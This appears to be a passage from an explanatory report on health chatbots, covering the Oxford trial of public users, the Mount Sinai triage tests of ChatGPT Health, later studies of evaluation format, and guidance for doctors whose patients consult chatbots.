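Given the whole scenario, the chatbots named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right response 56.3% of the time. People using the same chatbots named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right response less than 44.2% of the time. People without a chatbot did just as well at choosing a response and clearly better at naming a condition. Their odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, which means that if a third of the chatbot users named a relevant condition, nearly half of the people without a chatbot did.

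The conversations show where the chatbots' knowledge got lost.

| Stage | Cases with a relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Chatbot given the whole scenario | 94.9% |
| Chatbot's replies to a person | About 69% |
| The person's final answer | Under 34.5% |

Part of the loss came from what people typed. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that in 16 of them the first message left out important information. In nine of those 16, the person never added any more symptoms. Two people described nearly the same symptoms of a bleed around the brain, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. According to Riddle (2026), in *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, the person sent to hospital had used the phrase "the worst headache I've ever had", which doctors learn to listen for but few patients know is important.

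The rest of the loss came after the chatbots answered. They suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were on the doctors' lists. People then chose about 1.3 conditions, of which 39% were right. This was barely better than choosing at random from the chatbots' suggestions.

The usual ways of testing chatbots would not have revealed how well people did with them. The models' scores on medical exam questions about the same conditions hardly predicted people's results, and in some cases a model scored above 80% while the people using it scored below 20%. When language models played the patients instead, they did better than the real people, and their results varied less.

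The trial has two main weaknesses as a guide to 2026. The participants were imagining an illness, and someone who really has a terrible headache would probably describe it differently and care more about the answer. The models are also old. OpenAI told Riddle that it had since corrected some of the problems in the version the Oxford team used, which is plausible because newer models ask more questions. But better knowledge alone would not solve the problem, because the chatbots could already identify the right answer nearly 95% of the time.

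Chatbots may get fuller information from people by asking about their situation before giving advice. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), Google researchers built a chatbot that did this, and 130 users preferred it to an ordinary model, finding it more helpful and better tailored. The Oxford trial is a reason for caution, because people can like a chatbot and still make a poor decision afterwards.

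### ChatGPT Health and urgent symptoms

ChatGPT Health opened to its first users in January 2026, and within weeks researchers at Mount Sinai in New York had tested its triage, meaning how well it tells people when to seek care. For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 medical scenarios, each with and without test results. They varied each of these 60 versions in 16 ways, for example by changing the patient's race or adding a friend who thought the symptoms were minor. The tool had to choose one of four answers: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now.

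ChatGPT did well on cases of moderate urgency and badly on the most and least urgent ones. It recommended less urgent care than the doctors had for 33 of the 64 emergencies (51.6%), and more urgent care for 83 of the 128 cases that needed no doctor (64.8%). In some borderline cases, a friend's reassurance raised the share of changed recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%.

The headline miss rate of 51.6% comes from only two conditions: an asthma attack in a man who had used his inhaler four times without relief, and early diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. In a separate check of four textbook emergencies, including stroke and severe allergic reactions, the tool missed none out of 128. Including those would lower the miss rate to 17%. Neither figure estimates how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies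 in general, because the researchers chose the cases rather than sampling them from real patients.

In all 33 misses, the tool recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and a delay of a day could kill someone with either condition. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT Health shows inconsistent safety safeguards in high-risk medical scenarios* reports that the tool often told patients to stay at home or wait for a routine appointment, which makes the errors sound worse than they were.

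Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that a banner with a suicide crisis line number appeared for only 4 of 14 descriptions of suicidal thoughts. It appeared more reliably when the patient had no method in mind than when they had one. This may be the most worrying result, because doctors treat a specific method as a sign of greater danger.

OpenAI replied that the test did not reflect how people use the product. A spokesperson said that ChatGPT Health is meant for conversations in which people add details in reply to follow-up questions, according to Digital Health Insights. The researchers had told the tool to choose a single answer even if it would normally ask a question. They responded that their descriptions were clearer than anything a worried patient would type, so the tool should do worse in real use.

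Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested part of this dispute in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They could not use ChatGPT Health in Australia, so they gave the same cases to six ordinary models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They changed either the wording of the case or the form of the answer, but kept the medical facts the same. The table shows the results for the four versions of the two emergencies.

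| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Scored as not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 35.4% |
| Like a patient's message | Free text | 50.0% |
| Like a patient's message | One of four letters | 20.8% |

Every free-text answer that lost marks had been scored as "within 24 to 48 hours". For the diabetic patient without test results, the typical reply was to check blood sugar and ketones immediately, get seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not check them. A language model then turned this advice into one of four letters, and it often chose the less urgent one. Of all the free-text replies, 60% depended on something the patient still had to check or report, and 37% asked the patient a direct question.

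In an earlier experiment by the same team, the format had the opposite effect. Three of the models chose the emergency department for an asthma case in at most 24% of attempts when they had to answer with a letter, but in every attempt when they answered in free text. So OpenAI is right that the test format matters a lot, but it does not always make the models look worse.

The doctors also disagreed about how urgently these patients needed care. Ramaswamy's team wrote that no experienced clinician would delay it. A doctor on the Australian team thought a same-day visit was appropriate for the asthma patient without test results, who could still speak in full sentences. Since asthma produced most of the misses, the headline figure depends heavily on who is right about that patient.

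Neither team tested a real conversation. Showing that ChatGPT Health asks good questions would not be enough, because the Oxford participants often failed to give the chatbot the information it needed. Fraile Navarro and colleagues suggest scripting the patient's replies in advance, so that a model can ask its questions before anyone scores its advice. This would test the product more fairly, though a scripted patient would still be more cooperative than a frightened one.

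### What makes people believe an answer

Two of the Oxford participants explained their choices as if the chatbot were a person, and one said that "the AI seemed pretty confident". In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), chatbots asked to rate their own confidence rated it as high in 95.6% of 1,665 answers. These included all 23 answers that underestimated an emergency, so a reader could not have used the ratings to spot those errors.

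People still say they would follow a doctor's advice more readily than a chatbot's, according to *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of earlier experiments. Most of that evidence concerns what people say they would do. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* covers the largest set of real conversations, 116,890 sessions on the public symptom checker Symptomate, but it too recorded where users intended to go for care, not where they went.

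Records of patients' actions suggest that many ignore even urgent advice. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, another review, reports that in 53% of the cases one tool marked as emergencies, the patient had no recorded emergency visit within 48 hours. Some of these patients may have got better or gone to a hospital whose records the researchers did not have. The review found no serious harm attributed to such tools, but most of the studies were too small to detect rare harms.

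The Oxford trial gives little reason to expect links to help people much in deciding what to believe. Command R+, the model that searched the web for its answers, mentioned a relevant condition in 73% of conversations, more often than the other two models. Yet its users named the fewest relevant conditions at the end. The difference between the models was small and could be due to chance, but web search did not solve the problem.

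Links may raise trust without good reason, because readers who don't open a link can't tell whether it supports the sentence. The people most likely to open links are probably those who already doubt the answer.

### Who stays away from the doctor

Many people use chatbots to decide whether they need a doctor. *CARE-Bench* (2026) reports that 41% of the adults in KFF's poll who had used AI for health information gave this as a major reason. Since 32% of adults had used AI in this way, that is about 13% of all US adults. The figure does not show how many of them then stayed at home, or how many were right to do so.

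Chatbots also lead some people to see doctors. In *More than Decision Support* (2026), a diary study of patients, one woman had her ear examined after she described her symptoms to two chatbots and both told her to get it checked promptly. Other participants used chatbots to decide whether they needed a second visit or to compare types of surgery. The Chinese parents with a vaccine chatbot consulted professionals nearly three times as often as those without one.

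The Mount Sinai test suggests that ChatGPT Health might increase visits for minor problems, since it recommended unnecessary doctor visits for most patients with mild illnesses. When given no test results, it recommended a visit for a simple sore throat 13 times out of 16. If people followed this advice, they would waste appointments. The rarer mistakes about emergencies could lead to deaths, and the average number of visits would not reveal either problem.

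Whether staying away from a doctor does harm also depends on what other care the patient could have had. According to OpenAI figures reported by Digital Health Insights, about 70% of health conversations take place outside normal clinic hours, and more than 580,000 messages a week come from places over half an hour from a hospital. Robert Wachter told Riddle that chatbots give advice "substantially better than nothing", and better than a second cousin's. This seems right for someone who could not have seen a doctor that night, but it is less reassuring for a patient who cancelled an appointment.

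### In the consulting room

Patients have brought internet printouts to doctors for decades, and research found that they often still treated the doctor as the main authority. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* explains that a web search gives people scattered and often contradictory pages, while a chatbot gives one coherent explanation that includes the details they typed. Patients may find the chatbot's explanation harder to give up.

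A doctor with ten minutes cannot check a long ChatGPT answer line by line. The most useful thing to ask is probably whether the patient has already changed anything because of it, such as stopping a medicine, skipping a dose or starting a supplement. The patient can often show the doctor the conversation on their phone.

The most common errors in the tests came from details the model did not have, so the doctor should read the patient's messages as carefully as the reply and check whether they left out age, pregnancy, a kidney problem or the date of an earlier dose. For a vaccine schedule, the doctor should check which country and year the answer applies to, and whose recommendations it follows. If the answer has links, it makes sense to open the one behind the claim the patient plans to act on. The doctor can also check that claim against a current guideline.

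*Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, a post on the American Academy of Family Physicians' website, takes a similar view of what these tools are good for. It lists summarising research or test results and preparing questions for a visit among their uses, but warns about ChatGPT Health's performance on urgent problems. Adam Rodman, a hospital doctor who studies AI at Harvard Medical School, gives patients nearly the same advice. He told Riddle that a good time to use a chatbot is just before or after seeing a doctor, and he discourages people from using one to decide whether something is an emergency.

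There is some evidence that chatbots can help patients prepare for appointments. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), researchers offered 5,960 American adults on the Google Health app either a chatbot with minimal instructions or one of two versions designed to prepare people for an appointment. People who used the designed versions more often felt prepared and confident about what to ask. Clinicians rated those conversations as more comprehensive and about equally safe. The researchers surveyed people right after the conversation, before they had seen a doctor, so the study cannot show whether the appointments went better.

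Doctors who use AI have had some of the same trouble as the public. Bean and colleagues describe an earlier study in which doctors with a language model were only slightly better at diagnosis than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone. In another, AI did not help radiologists read chest X-rays, although it read them better than they did. Evidently, even experts do not always recognise when a machine is right. Using AI may also harm the relationship between patients and doctors, since the review of earlier experiments found that people trusted a doctor less, and were less inclined to seek care, when they learned that the doctor used AI to help with a diagnosis.
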